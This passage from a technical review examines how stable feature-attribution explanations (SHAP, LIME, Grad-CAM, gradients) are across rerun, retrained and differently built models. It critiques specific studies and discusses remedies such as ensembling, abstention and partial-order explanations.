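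A direct test would average the LIME, SHAP and gradient maps down to Grad-CAM's grid, compare all the methods at that resolution, and correct each method's result for how much its maps of different images agree. None of these studies reports such a test, so although Grad-CAM certainly produces identical maps when rerun, its advantage over pixel-level methods is unproven.

The table groups the results by what changed between the two explanations being compared. Only Young and colleagues report how much a method's explanations varied when nothing changed.

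| Study | Same network, explanation rerun | Same architecture, retrained | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues | SSIM 1 for Grad-CAM, 0.92 for Kernel SHAP | About 20% variation in SSIM for both (training samples and settings also differed) | Not tested |
| Arun and colleagues, pneumonia only | Not reported | Considerable differences for all five methods | Grad-CAM most similar by rank correlation |
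| Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax and pneumonia | Not reported | XRAI highest, SSIM 0.64 and 0.84 | XRAI highest, SSIM 0.49 and 0.75 |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Not reported | Grad-CAM, XRAI and both versions of integrated gradients passed | Grad-CAM, XRAI and integrated gradients passed |
| Watson and colleagues, X-rays | Not reported | Consistency 0.33 for SHAP, 0.17 for integrated gradients | Not tested |
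| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Not reported | Correlation 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM, 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME (backbones frozen) | Low to moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME |
| Parajuli and Racharak | Not reported | Smaller differences for LIME and SHAP | Largest differences for LIME and SHAP |

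## What comparisons on tabular data and text have found

Explanation methods are easier to compare on tabular data than on images. Every method scores the same features, such as income or age, so researchers don't have to reconcile grids or segments. Small models also train fast enough that researchers can produce hundreds of them. The results still need careful reading because some depend on software details, such as whether the random seed affects training.

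### Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP and LIME

Müller and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP, LIME and three gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) on networks that differed only in their initial weights. The networks for the three tabular datasets were small, with 8 to 48 hidden units. For AG News, a collection of news texts averaging 43 words, they trained BiLSTMs.

The table shows the average Euclidean distance between two runs on the same network for different numbers of samples. The last column is for the largest number tested, which was 300 for AG News and 125 for the other datasets.

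| Dataset | Features | Method | 25 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 16 | Kernel SHAP | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | | LIME | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | Kernel SHAP | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | | LIME | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | Kernel SHAP | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| | | LIME | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
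| AG News | about 43 | Kernel SHAP | 64,800 | 334,000 | 6,390,000 | 0.95 |
| | | LIME | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The enormous values probably arise because Kernel SHAP fits a regression with one unknown per feature. With 25 samples and 30 features, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the data don't determine the scores. On Dry Bean, which has only 16 features, 25 samples gave noisy but usable results. The problem matters in practice because 25 samples is the default for Kernel SHAP in Captum, the library that Müller and colleagues used.

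LIME's and Kernel SHAP's scores are on different scales, so LIME's smaller distances do not show that it is more stable. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would also divide its distances by ten.

Müller and colleagues used 300 samples per explanation when comparing networks. If the noise keeps shrinking with the square root of the number of samples, two Kernel SHAP runs on the same breast cancer network still differ by about 0.025 per feature. The scores for an input add up to a difference between two probabilities, so the average score of the 30 features cannot exceed 0.033. The sampling noise is therefore large enough to reorder many features.

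### How much the networks' explanations differed

Müller and colleagues compared every pair of networks by four measures: the top features, the top features with their signs, the Euclidean distance, and the Euclidean distance between absolute scores. Explanations differed a great deal in nearly all cases by the two measures of top features. The gradient methods' explanations were close by Euclidean distance on the simpler tabular datasets. Small differences in the scores can be enough to change the ranking, as in the earlier example of two nearly equal explanations.

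Müller and colleagues report the differences between networks only as histograms, without averages for each method. For Kernel SHAP and LIME, they also divided the Euclidean distances by the largest one observed, so the most different pair of networks has a distance of 1 whether its explanations differ slightly or completely. The histograms therefore cannot show whether Kernel SHAP or LIME varies more.

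Müller and colleagues remark that Kernel SHAP or LIME seems to offer the best chance of keeping explanations somewhat consistent when a company updates its model. But they also report a wide range of distances for both methods on every dataset, so their remark is at most a cautious comparison with the gradient methods.

This is plausible because a gradient measures the slope at a single point, while SHAP and LIME measure the effect of larger changes, and two models with similar outputs can have very different slopes. For example, at x = 1, the earlier models A(x) = x and B(x) = x + 0.2·sin(20x) have gradients of 1 and 2.63, but their SHAP values, with zero as the background, are 1 and 1.18.

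Sampling noise also makes the remark more plausible, because it can only have made Kernel SHAP and LIME look less consistent. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients have no such noise. Müller and colleagues measured the noise but did not subtract it, unlike Hwang and colleagues, who varied the training seed and the explainer seed separately. But a bank could not conclude from Müller and colleagues' study that its customers would keep the same main reasons after an update, or that it should prefer Kernel SHAP to LIME or the reverse.

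### Method disagreement depends on the model

Krishna and colleagues studied disagreement between explanation methods on only a few models per dataset. Müller and colleagues asked whether the same methods disagree on every equally accurate network. They compared five methods, which form ten pairs (LIME and Kernel SHAP are one pair). For each network, they ranked the pairs by how similar their explanations were, then computed Kendall's correlation between the rankings of different networks. The table shows the means and standard deviations of these correlations.

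| Measure | AG News | Dry Bean | Breast Cancer | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top features | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 0.66 ± 0.31 | 0.63 ± 0.28 |
| Top features with signs | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.37 | 0.73 ± 0.24 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.77 ± 0.29 | 0.69 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.11 |
| Euclidean distance, absolute scores | 0.79 ± 0.20 | 0.85 ± 0.15 | 0.81 ± 0.18 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |

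These averages are too high because Müller and colleagues kept only statistically significant correlations. With ten items to rank, a correlation must be at least about 0.51 in absolute value to be significant, so all the weaker ones were dropped. If every remaining correlation on Dry Bean were between 0.51 and 1, an average of 0.57 would allow a standard deviation of at most 0.16. The actual standard deviation is 0.38, so some pairs of networks must have had largely opposite rankings.

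No ranking of the method pairs held across all datasets and measures. LIME and Kernel SHAP may therefore agree well on one network but not on another with the same architecture and accuracy.

### Which training randomness matters

Müller and colleagues varied only the initial weights. Apicella and colleagues also varied the order of the training data and the dropout pattern, changing one source of variation at a time. The tabular datasets Apicella and colleagues used were ISOLET (617 acoustic features of spoken letters), handwritten digits (64 features) and simulated waveforms (21 features). They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and explained them with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which covers parts of the input. They did not test SHAP or LIME.

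On tabular data, explanations generally agreed least when the networks' initial weights differed, and shared more top features when only data order or dropout differed. Varying all three gave results close to those for initial weights alone, so Müller and colleagues' experiment probably captures most of the variation that retraining on the same data would cause.

Different initial weights also produced the most disagreement about predictions. These networks varied more in accuracy, so fewer of them fell within a given tolerance of the best one. The result is convincing because smaller sets normally have lower ambiguity.

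The earlier example with two identical features suggests why initial weights matter so much. Training never changed the difference between the two weights, and would not have done so with the examples in another order. When features are strongly correlated but not identical, training changes the difference only slowly, and part of it can remain when training ends.

However, Apicella and colleagues used the same initial weights for all the networks that differed only in data order, and did the same for those that differed only in dropout. Data order might matter more with different initial weights.

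The three sources differed much less on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that chance overlap is more likely when the top 10% contains about 307 values, as on CIFAR-10, than when it contains only a few. But two random selections overlap by 10% on average in both cases, and the overlap only varies less when the selections are larger. The image networks also had a different architecture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

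Poiret and colleagues found that explanations within a Rashomon set tend to become more stable as the training set grows, according to Apicella and colleagues. This fits Hwang and colleagues' result that retraining mattered more on their two small datasets.

### Tree models and linear models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) makes a much larger comparison between different kinds of model, covering 24 datasets with 4 to 856 features. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained a random forest, three types of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and a logistic regression, a linear model for classification, all with default settings and three seeds each.

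The comparison includes only inputs that all five models assigned to the same class, on average 68.3% of the test data. Comparing all ten pairs of models on each input gave 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of them, the Spearman correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

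The tree models also differed among themselves. The three types of boosted trees had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with one another, but only 0.59 to 0.61 with the random forest. The correlations varied even more between datasets. In a dataset about forged banknotes, with four features, 12.3% of the correlations were below 0.5, compared with 61.4% in CNAE-9, a text dataset with 856 features.

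Thackshanaramana also looked at the top three features, which an applicant is more likely to see. At least one differed in 76.8% of the comparisons. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An audit for sex discrimination could reach different conclusions depending on which model the auditor explained.

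An example from the COMPAS data is less convincing. XGBoost and logistic regression both classed one defendant as high-risk, but XGBoost's top feature was prior convictions and the logistic regression's was age. Thackshanaramana reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations. The correlation calculated from the printed scores is at least 0.6, however one treats features that appear in only one list, because each model's top feature is second in the other's list.

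#### Same class, different outputs

Thackshanaramana counts these models as equivalent in their predictions when they choose the same class, even if their probabilities differ. If one model gives an applicant a 55% risk of default and another gives 95%, both may reject the application. SHAP explains the predicted risk rather than the rejection, so its values add up to different totals for the two models. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average (79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree models).

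A theorem in the paper attributes the gap to interactions, such as an effect of income that depends on age. Trees can represent interactions, but a linear model without extra terms cannot. Interactions plausibly cause much of the gap, but it can remain without them, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose the youngest and oldest drivers have the most accidents, and age doesn't interact with any other feature. A tree model can follow the U-shaped curve, but a linear model has to fit a straight line and may give age a score close to zero.

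Some of the gap may also come from the software. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models but Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression. If TreeSHAP ran in its path-dependent variant, the two estimators could give different values even for the same function. On CNAE-9, 1,000 samples is also barely more than the number of features, and Müller and colleagues' results show that Kernel SHAP can perform badly in that situation. A linear model needs no sampling, since its SHAP values follow directly from its weights.

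#### A smaller gap with LIME

When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME, the average correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between a tree model and a linear one. The gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, but these figures don't support the conclusion that LIME gives more reliable explanations when a company changes its type of model.

The LIME result comes from only five of the 24 datasets, none with more than 20 features. SHAP explanations for tree models agreed least with those for linear models on datasets with more than 50 features, where the average correlation was 0.287. A fair comparison would have used SHAP on the same five datasets.

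LIME can also average away the curves and interactions that distinguish a tree model from a linear one, as Thackshanaramana points out. Sampling noise can shrink the gap further. If the correlation between two LIME runs on the same model is 0.8, noise also reduces correlations between different models to about 0.8 times their noise-free values, so a real gap of 0.10 would appear as about 0.08. But LIME treats all models the same way, so its gap cannot come from a difference between estimators. Some of SHAP's larger gap may come from such a difference rather than from the models.

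### A seed that may change nothing

Another experiment, which Thackshanaramana considers the central result, compares XGBoost models trained with different seeds on 20 datasets, with the training and test data held fixed. Their explanations had an average correlation of 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000. Between explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression, the correlation was 0.369, and it was below 0.5 in 61.9% of these comparisons. Thackshanaramana concludes that training randomness explains none of the disagreement.

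A perfect correlation on 20 datasets is a reason to check whether the models differed at all. XGBoost can train each tree on a random part of the records or features, but its documentation lists a default of 1 for both sampling fractions, which means that every tree uses all the records and features. With these defaults, changing the seed should produce the same model.

Thackshanaramana says that the main study used default settings. If this experiment did too, it compared each model with itself. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, results can differ slightly between runs because of rounding and parallel computation, but differences that small would rarely change a ranking.

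The experiment would then have had no training randomness, so it could not show that such randomness has no effect. The missing randomness also inflates the reported effect size, Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups by their typical spread. The gap is 0.631, and the spread is 0.321 for the mixed pairs and zero for the XGBoost pairs, which gives the reported 2.78. If retraining had produced different models, the XGBoost pairs would have agreed less and varied more, and both changes would have reduced d.

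The low agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression does not depend on the seeds. To compare it with the effect of retraining, the experimenter has to either make training random, for example by giving each tree a random 80% of the records, or train the models on different samples of the records. The experimenter then has to check that the models' predicted probabilities differ before comparing their explanations.

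### Disagreement between neural networks

A third experiment in the same paper includes neural networks, for which the seed does matter. Its tree models are XGBoost and random forests, and its linear models are logistic and ridge regression.

| Models compared | Mean Spearman correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
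| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations for two neural networks agreed barely more than those for a neural network and a tree model, so for neural networks, the kind of model explains little of the disagreement, contrary to the paper's title. Thackshanaramana suggests that the networks reach different solutions because their initial weights and training order differ. This fits Apicella and colleagues' results, but Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover it. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise if the networks' explanations came from Kernel SHAP.

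The figure for a linear model paired with a tree model also varies between experiments, from 0.415 in the main study to 0.369 in the experiment with fixed data and 0.525 here. The choice of datasets and models thus matters about as much as some of the differences in the table, such as the one between this pairing and a pair of neural networks. The order at the top of the table is more reliable, because linear models agreed well with one another in both experiments that tested this. In the other experiment, the figures for six linear variants were 0.76 to 0.83.

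### Do explanations fall into clusters?

Averages of this kind can hide whether explanations vary gradually or whether equally accurate models fall into a few distinct groups. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, proposes a method for finding such groups. It trains a model many times and averages the absolute SHAP values over the test data, which gives one list of feature importances per model. A clustering program then checks whether the lists form separate groups. (Bensmail has filed a provisional patent on the method.)

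The main experiment trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten train-test splits of breast cancer data and of COMPAS. The program found two well-separated clusters in every split of both datasets. Accuracy was the same in both clusters, at about 96% for breast cancer and 69% for COMPAS.

These clusters came from changes in C, which controls how strongly the regression penalises large weights and ranged from 0.01 to 100. When Bensmail fixed C at 1, all 1,000 explanations were practically identical. Training added no randomness, because this kind of logistic regression has only one solution once the data and settings are fixed, and Bensmail used an algorithm that always finds it. A bank that retrains a logistic regression on the same data with the same settings will therefore get the same explanations, but one that chooses the penalty anew each time may not.

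The choice of model can matter for individuals. In one division of the breast cancer data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each cluster. For one malignant tumour, the first model gave a 72% probability of malignancy and the second gave 4%.

The evidence for two distinct clusters is weaker, because the method can produce two clusters from evenly spread explanations. Before clustering, it subtracts the average explanation from each list and rescales the result to length 1. If the explanations vary evenly along a line, at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, their average is zero and rescaling turns them into −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Bensmail describes the explanations as lying along a smooth curve, so something similar may have happened in the experiments. One passage of the paper mentions the rescaling but not the subtraction, so it's not certain that the experiments used both.

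Bensmail also reports that both clusters contain values of C from nearly the whole range, and concludes that models with similar penalties can have distinct explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the method. The single solution changes smoothly with C, so two models with almost the same C and the same data should have almost the same explanation. If the values of C are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their average is 10.9, and the average in most of the clusters is close to that, as it would be if the runs had been divided at random. Either something else differed between the runs, or the values of C were matched with the wrong explanations.

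Bensmail also found two regions of explanations for random forests on the breast cancer data, with similar accuracy in both. Forests have built-in randomness because each tree uses a random sample of the records and features. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what varied between the forests. According to the description of the experiment, they also had different settings, such as the maximum depth and the number of features considered at each split, but the results mention only the built-in randomness. If the settings varied, the two regions may correspond to different settings.

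### Text

In text, each word is usually a feature, so an explanation method has to estimate many scores, most of them small. This is a particular problem for Kernel SHAP. On AG News, two runs with 300 samples on the same network were still 0.95 apart, or about 0.14 per word. The scores for a text add up to at most 1, so the average score of its 43 words is at most 0.023, about a sixth of the difference between runs. Müller and colleagues used these 300-sample explanations to compare networks, so their Kernel SHAP results for text are very weak evidence about the networks.

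The study doesn't give a typical LIME score to compare the noise with. The clearest evidence about LIME on text is therefore still Madhyastha and Jain's experiment with retrained classifiers, described earlier.

Müller and colleagues did not find that disagreement between methods was less predictable on text than on tables, although earlier work had suggested it was. When they ranked pairs of methods by how much their top features agreed, the rankings were about as consistent for the news networks as for the tabular ones. But there were only 20 news networks, and the same filter for significant correlations affects these figures.

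Explanations also appear to be unstable for language models. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bogaert and colleagues in which explanations for the same texts differed substantially between large language models that performed similarly but had different training settings.

### SHAP against LIME

None of these experiments both runs SHAP and LIME on the same models and inputs and separates the differences between models from the noise of each method. Even such an experiment would not produce one answer that holds for every applicant, because the two methods measure different things. In a linear model, LIME without binning scores each feature by its weight, while SHAP multiplies that weight by the distance of the feature's value from its average.

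The table shows two invented pairs of equally accurate credit models, each pair with a different applicant. All the models use income and age, measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Applicant (income, age) | Weights in model 1 | Weights in model 2 | Top feature with LIME | Top feature with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | Age, then income | Income in both |
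| (0.6, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1) | Income in both | Income, then age |

The first applicant has an unusually high income, so SHAP ranks income first for both models, although model 1 is more sensitive to age. For the second applicant, both models are more sensitive to income, so LIME's top feature stays the same. SHAP's top feature changes because the applicant's age is further from the average than their income is.

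SHAP therefore looks more consistent for the first applicant and LIME for the second, even though there is no sampling noise and both methods describe the models correctly. Average consistency over a dataset depends on how many applicants of each kind the dataset contains. A bank choosing between the methods should test them on its own applicants and report the results for unusual and typical applicants separately.

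## Reducing and reporting the variation

If the main reasons a bank gives for a credit decision change from one model to the next, the bank can train a more stable model, average several models, or tell applicants how much the reasons depend on the model. Before choosing, it has to know how much of the change comes from the explanation method.

The first step should therefore be to reduce explainer variation, since it is computational error and of no use to readers. For LIME and SHAP, it can be reduced by drawing more samples and averaging several runs. The repairs to LIME's sampling can make some of this unnecessary, but K-Means backgrounds make SHAP's reruns agree partly by changing what SHAP compares the applicant with. Grad-CAM and attention maps don't need this step.

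The next step is to run the explainer several times on each of many models to measure how much explanations vary between models. Thackshanaramana reports a variance of 0.145 between models, compared with 0.007 between reruns of Kernel SHAP and zero between reruns of TreeSHAP, so reruns can account for only about a twentieth of the variation there. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature changed in 43% of reruns on an unchanged network. Averaging over ten models, each explained with its own background sample, would make those explanations steadier, but averaging ten runs on one model would remove the same rerun noise without extra training.

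If a good deal of model variation remains, the bank can reduce it or report it.

### Averaging models

An ensemble combines several trained models, usually by averaging their outputs. If the models differ only by chance, the average of n models has 1/√n the standard deviation of a single model.

Suppose debts score 5 points higher than a new job on average over all random seeds, and this lead has a standard deviation of 5 points between models. If the lead is normally distributed, a single model reverses the order 16% of the time and an average of four models 2% of the time. But if the average lead is 1 point, an average of four still reverses the order 34% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 68 models.

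Ley and colleagues tested averaging on five financial datasets. For each dataset, they drew 50 ensembles with no members in common from their 1,000 networks and compared the explanations of every pair. The table shows how often two ensembles' DeepSHAP explanations had the same top five features, in any order, with the same signs.

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Averages of four | Four networks, combined method |
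|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 23 | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 60% | 62% |

The combined method gets more varied models from each trained network. It first trains a curve between the weights of two networks so that the error stays nearly constant along it, and takes further networks from points on the curve. It then adds small random changes to the weights of each network and averages all the outputs. With input gradients on HELOC, plain averaging needed 12 trained networks to reach 40% agreement, while the combined method needed two.

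The gains may be smaller in ordinary practice, because Ley and colleagues left out weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout so that the explanations would vary freely. Averaging also adds computation after training, because every network in the ensemble has to run for every prediction. Explaining an ensemble of 20 networks with Kernel SHAP therefore takes 20 times as many model evaluations as explaining a single network. The combined method reduces training but still has to run every network it generates.

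Even a very large ensemble's explanation converges only to the average for its own training procedure, so an equally large ensemble of decision forests could converge to a different average.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let an ensemble of models abstain from predicting. Each model votes for a class, and a two-sided binomial test checks whether the winner's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. The ensemble abstains if the p-value is above a threshold α. This keeps the probability at or below α that the ensemble returns a different class from the one most models from the training procedure would choose.

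At α = 0.05, even a unanimous vote of five models isn't statistically significant, since its p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With two classes, ten models need a majority of at least nine to one, and twenty need at least 15 to five.

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, and repeated this for each of two sources of variation. One was the random seed and the other the removal of a single training record. When only the seed varied, at least two of 24 single networks disagreed about the class of 57% of German Credit applicants. On the other tabular datasets, this happened for 6% to 10% of the test records. Selective ensembles never returned conflicting classes. With ten members, they abstained on 29% of German Credit applicants and on 3% to 6% of the inputs in each of the other datasets. With twenty, the figures were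 17% and 1% to 4%. (The ensembles of five never conflicted either, because they abstained on everything.)

The guarantee applies to the predicted classes but not to their explanations. Black and colleagues prove that two models can assign the same class to every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Their proof takes an arbitrary function and shifts it up or down by a constant in each region until its sign matches the class. The shift doesn't change the slope, and a gradient explanation uses only the slope.

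Their measurements of explanations use input gradients, not SHAP or LIME. On German Credit, two individual networks trained with different seeds shared 27% of their top five features for the same applicant, while one network's explanations for two different applicants shared 20%. Corrected for this baseline, the agreement is 0.09, where 0 is no better than the baseline and 1 is full agreement. On Taiwanese credit data, the shares were 76% and 55%, which gives 0.47.

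Averaging the members' gradients doubled agreement on the main measures, on average across the datasets. Abstention clearly improved agreement further on German Credit, but part of that gain comes from leaving out the hardest applicants. Those applicants still need a decision, and the figures don't measure how stable their explanations would be.

### When an average explanation describes the average model

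A bank that already has explanations from several models may want to average those instead of explaining the ensemble. With SHAP, the two are the same, because SHAP values are linear in the model. If f̄ is the average of M models, then

φ_i(f̄) = (1/M)·Σ φ_i(f_m).

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) credits this result to Shaikhina and colleagues, who showed that it holds for any attribution that is linear in the model.

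The average of the members' SHAP values equals the ensemble's SHAP values only if the members use the same background data and the ensemble averages the quantity that SHAP explains. If two models predict risks of 50% and 90%, the average risk is 70%, which corresponds to log odds of 0.85, but the average of the two models' log odds is 1.10. Averaging the SHAP values for the members' log odds therefore doesn't give the SHAP values for the log odds of the average risk. The equality also fails if the ensemble takes a majority vote.

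LIME has the same property if every model gets the same samples and weights and LIME does not select features. The fitted scores are then

(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW·y,

where Z contains the switches for each altered input, W the sample weights and y the model's outputs. Only y differs between models, so averaging the outputs averages the scores.

Feature selection breaks this rule, because LIME chooses the features separately for each model. Suppose it may keep only one feature, the switches are uncorrelated, and the models have these weights:

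| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 | Feature LIME keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | x1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | x3 |
| Average of A and B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | x2 |

LIME explains the average model using x2, which appears in neither member's explanation. Averaging the two members' explanations would give x1 and x3 instead.

Grad-CAM maps do not generally average in this way. If two networks have grids of the same size, one can treat all their channels as a single layer of the ensemble. Before ReLU, the ensemble's map is then the average of the two networks' maps. Suppose these are (4, −3) and (−2, 3), which average to (1, 0). If ReLU sets the negative values in each map to zero before averaging, the maps become (4, 0) and (0, 3), and their average of (2, 1.5) highlights a cell that is blank in the ensemble's map. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 before averaging distorts the result further.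 The averaged maps that Re Depaolini and Hasson compared between architectures are therefore summaries of ten networks, not Grad-CAM maps of an ensemble.

In all these cases, the average explanation describes the averaged model. If the bank deploys only one member of that average, the explanation may be wrong for the deployed model.

### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Averaging SHAP values across models produces a complete ranking even where the models disagree about the order. Laberge and colleagues show this with five small neural networks trained on simulated data, in which the features x1 and x2 played symmetrical roles, x3 had a smaller effect and x4 had none. At an input where x1 and x2 were also equal, four networks ranked x2 above x1, while the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x1 first. The average SHAP values were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, which suggested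 a difference that didn't exist in the data.

Their solution is to keep a statement only if every good model agrees with it. They apply the rule in three steps:

1. All the models must agree whether the prediction is above or below the average prediction.
2. A feature stays in the explanation only if its score has the same sign in every model.
3. One remaining feature ranks above another only if its score is at least as large in absolute value in every model.

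The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of features unordered. In the simulated example, x1 and x2 both rank above x3, but neither ranks above the other. x4 is excluded because its sign varies.

The same procedure works for a loan applicant. The table shows invented SHAP values, in percentage points of default risk, from three equally accurate models.

| Model | Debts | New job | Age |
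|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 18 | 10 | 7 |

In all three models, each feature raises the risk and debts matter most. The new job ranks above age in models A and C but below it in model B. The partial order therefore puts debts above both and leaves the new job and age unordered, whereas the average ranks the new job second. If model C had given age a score of −6, age would drop out of the explanation.

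Laberge and colleagues prove that, for linear attributions, every comparison in the partial order also holds in the ranking by average score if the tolerance is wide enough to include all the averaged models. The partial order may leave out some of the average ranking's comparisons.

#### Checking the whole Rashomon set

For some kinds of model, Laberge and colleagues check the rule on an entire Rashomon set instead of a sample of trained models. In additive regression, where each feature contributes separately, the scores for a given input range over

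best model's score ± c·√(extra error),

where the extra error is the mean squared error allowed above the minimum, and c depends on the data, the feature and the input. Allowing four times as much extra error doubles the range. For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least m of them. A feature's lowest possible SHAP value is then the average of its m lowest values in single trees. They choose m so that all these forests stay within the tolerance, which covers part of the Rashomon set but not necessarily all of it.

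A wider tolerance admits more models, so they agree on fewer statements. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements on which all the models agree against the tolerance, and look for a point beyond which the curve flattens. On a dataset of house prices, they chose a tolerance of 200 dollars above the lowest error. For the cheapest house, overall quality and the size of the first floor were the most important features. The lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best model, but it was left out of the explanation because its effect did not have the same sign in all the good models.

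Leaving a feature out doesn't mean it has no effect. Laberge and colleagues also modelled the risk scores that the COMPAS program assigned to defendants in Florida, and compared a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had a longer record but a lower score. In the best-fitting model, both age and race helped to explain the gap. Among models whose loss was at most 2% higher, age always explained the most, but some gave race the opposite sign. The data and the seven features in these models therefore don't settle whether race contributed. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't establish how COMPAS itself works.

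Most neural networks don't allow such exact calculations, so an experimenter has to check a sample of models, which can miss the ones that contradict a statement. If 5% of all good networks contradict it, ten networks chosen at random will all support it 60% of the time. It takes 59 networks to bring that chance below 5%. Sampling noise in the explainer causes the opposite error, because a single noisy run can remove a comparison on which the models agree. The explainer runs therefore have to come first here too.

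### A reliability score for each case

Thackshanaramana proposes a single number for how much an explanation depends on the choice of model. For k models that assign an input x to the same class, the reliability score is the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of their explanations:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1))·Σ ρ(φ_a(x), φ_b(x)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of models a and b. In the loan example, models A and C have the same ranking, so their correlation is 1. Model B's correlation with each of them is 0.5, which gives R = 0.67. Thackshanaramana treats scores above 0.7 as stable and scores below 0.5 as unreliable, and recommends disclosing the uncertainty in between.

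To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four of the five models in the main study and checked whether the explanation agreed with the fifth model's. It did 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when R was below 0.5. This suggests that the score can identify unstable cases, but Thackshanaramana calls it a heuristic without formal guarantees and says that the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test.

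The mix of models is another limitation. Four of the five were tree models, so a held-out model was usually similar to most of the models that produced the score. High agreement among tree models is weak evidence that a logistic regression would give the same explanation.

The score can also miss changes that matter to an applicant. If two models rank ten features in the same order except for swapping the top two, their correlation is 0.99, although the main reason is different. If age had a score of −6 in model C of the loan example, R would still be 0.67, even though the models would differ on whether the applicant's age raises or lowers the risk. The partial order would detect this change of sign.

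### Training choices that keep explanations steadier

An applicant who follows a bank's advice to earn more may find that the bank has retrained its model on newer data and now gives more weight to another factor. Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, looked for training choices that make this less likely. They used data on life expectancy, HELOC credit and income, and changed the training data by adding random noise or, for life expectancy, records from later years.

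Meyer and colleagues' theoretical analysis of gradients suggested stronger weight decay and smoother activation functions, which transform the output of each unit in a network. Softplus is smoother than the common choice, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The table shows the average change in the input gradient after they retrained networks on the extended life-expectancy data.

| Activation | Weight decay | Change in gradient |
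|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, moderately smooth | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, smoother | 0.001 | 0.076 |

The drop to 0.003 may exaggerate the benefit, because weight decay can shrink the gradients. If every gradient became a hundred times smaller, every change would too, even if the rankings were as unstable as before. Measures of the top features don't depend on the gradients' overall size, and they also improved with stronger weight decay and smoother activations.

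Continuing to train the old network on the new data changed the gradient less than retraining from scratch (0.122 against 0.150 for ReLU with a weight decay of 0.001). Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer training epochs also reduced the change. Meyer and colleagues recommend using the smoothest softplus and the strongest weight decay that don't reduce accuracy, and continuing to train the old network where possible. Their evidence comes only from tabular data.

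They also compared explanation methods. The table shows the average share of the top five features that stayed the same, with the same sign, after retraining.

| Method | Life expectancy | HELOC | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

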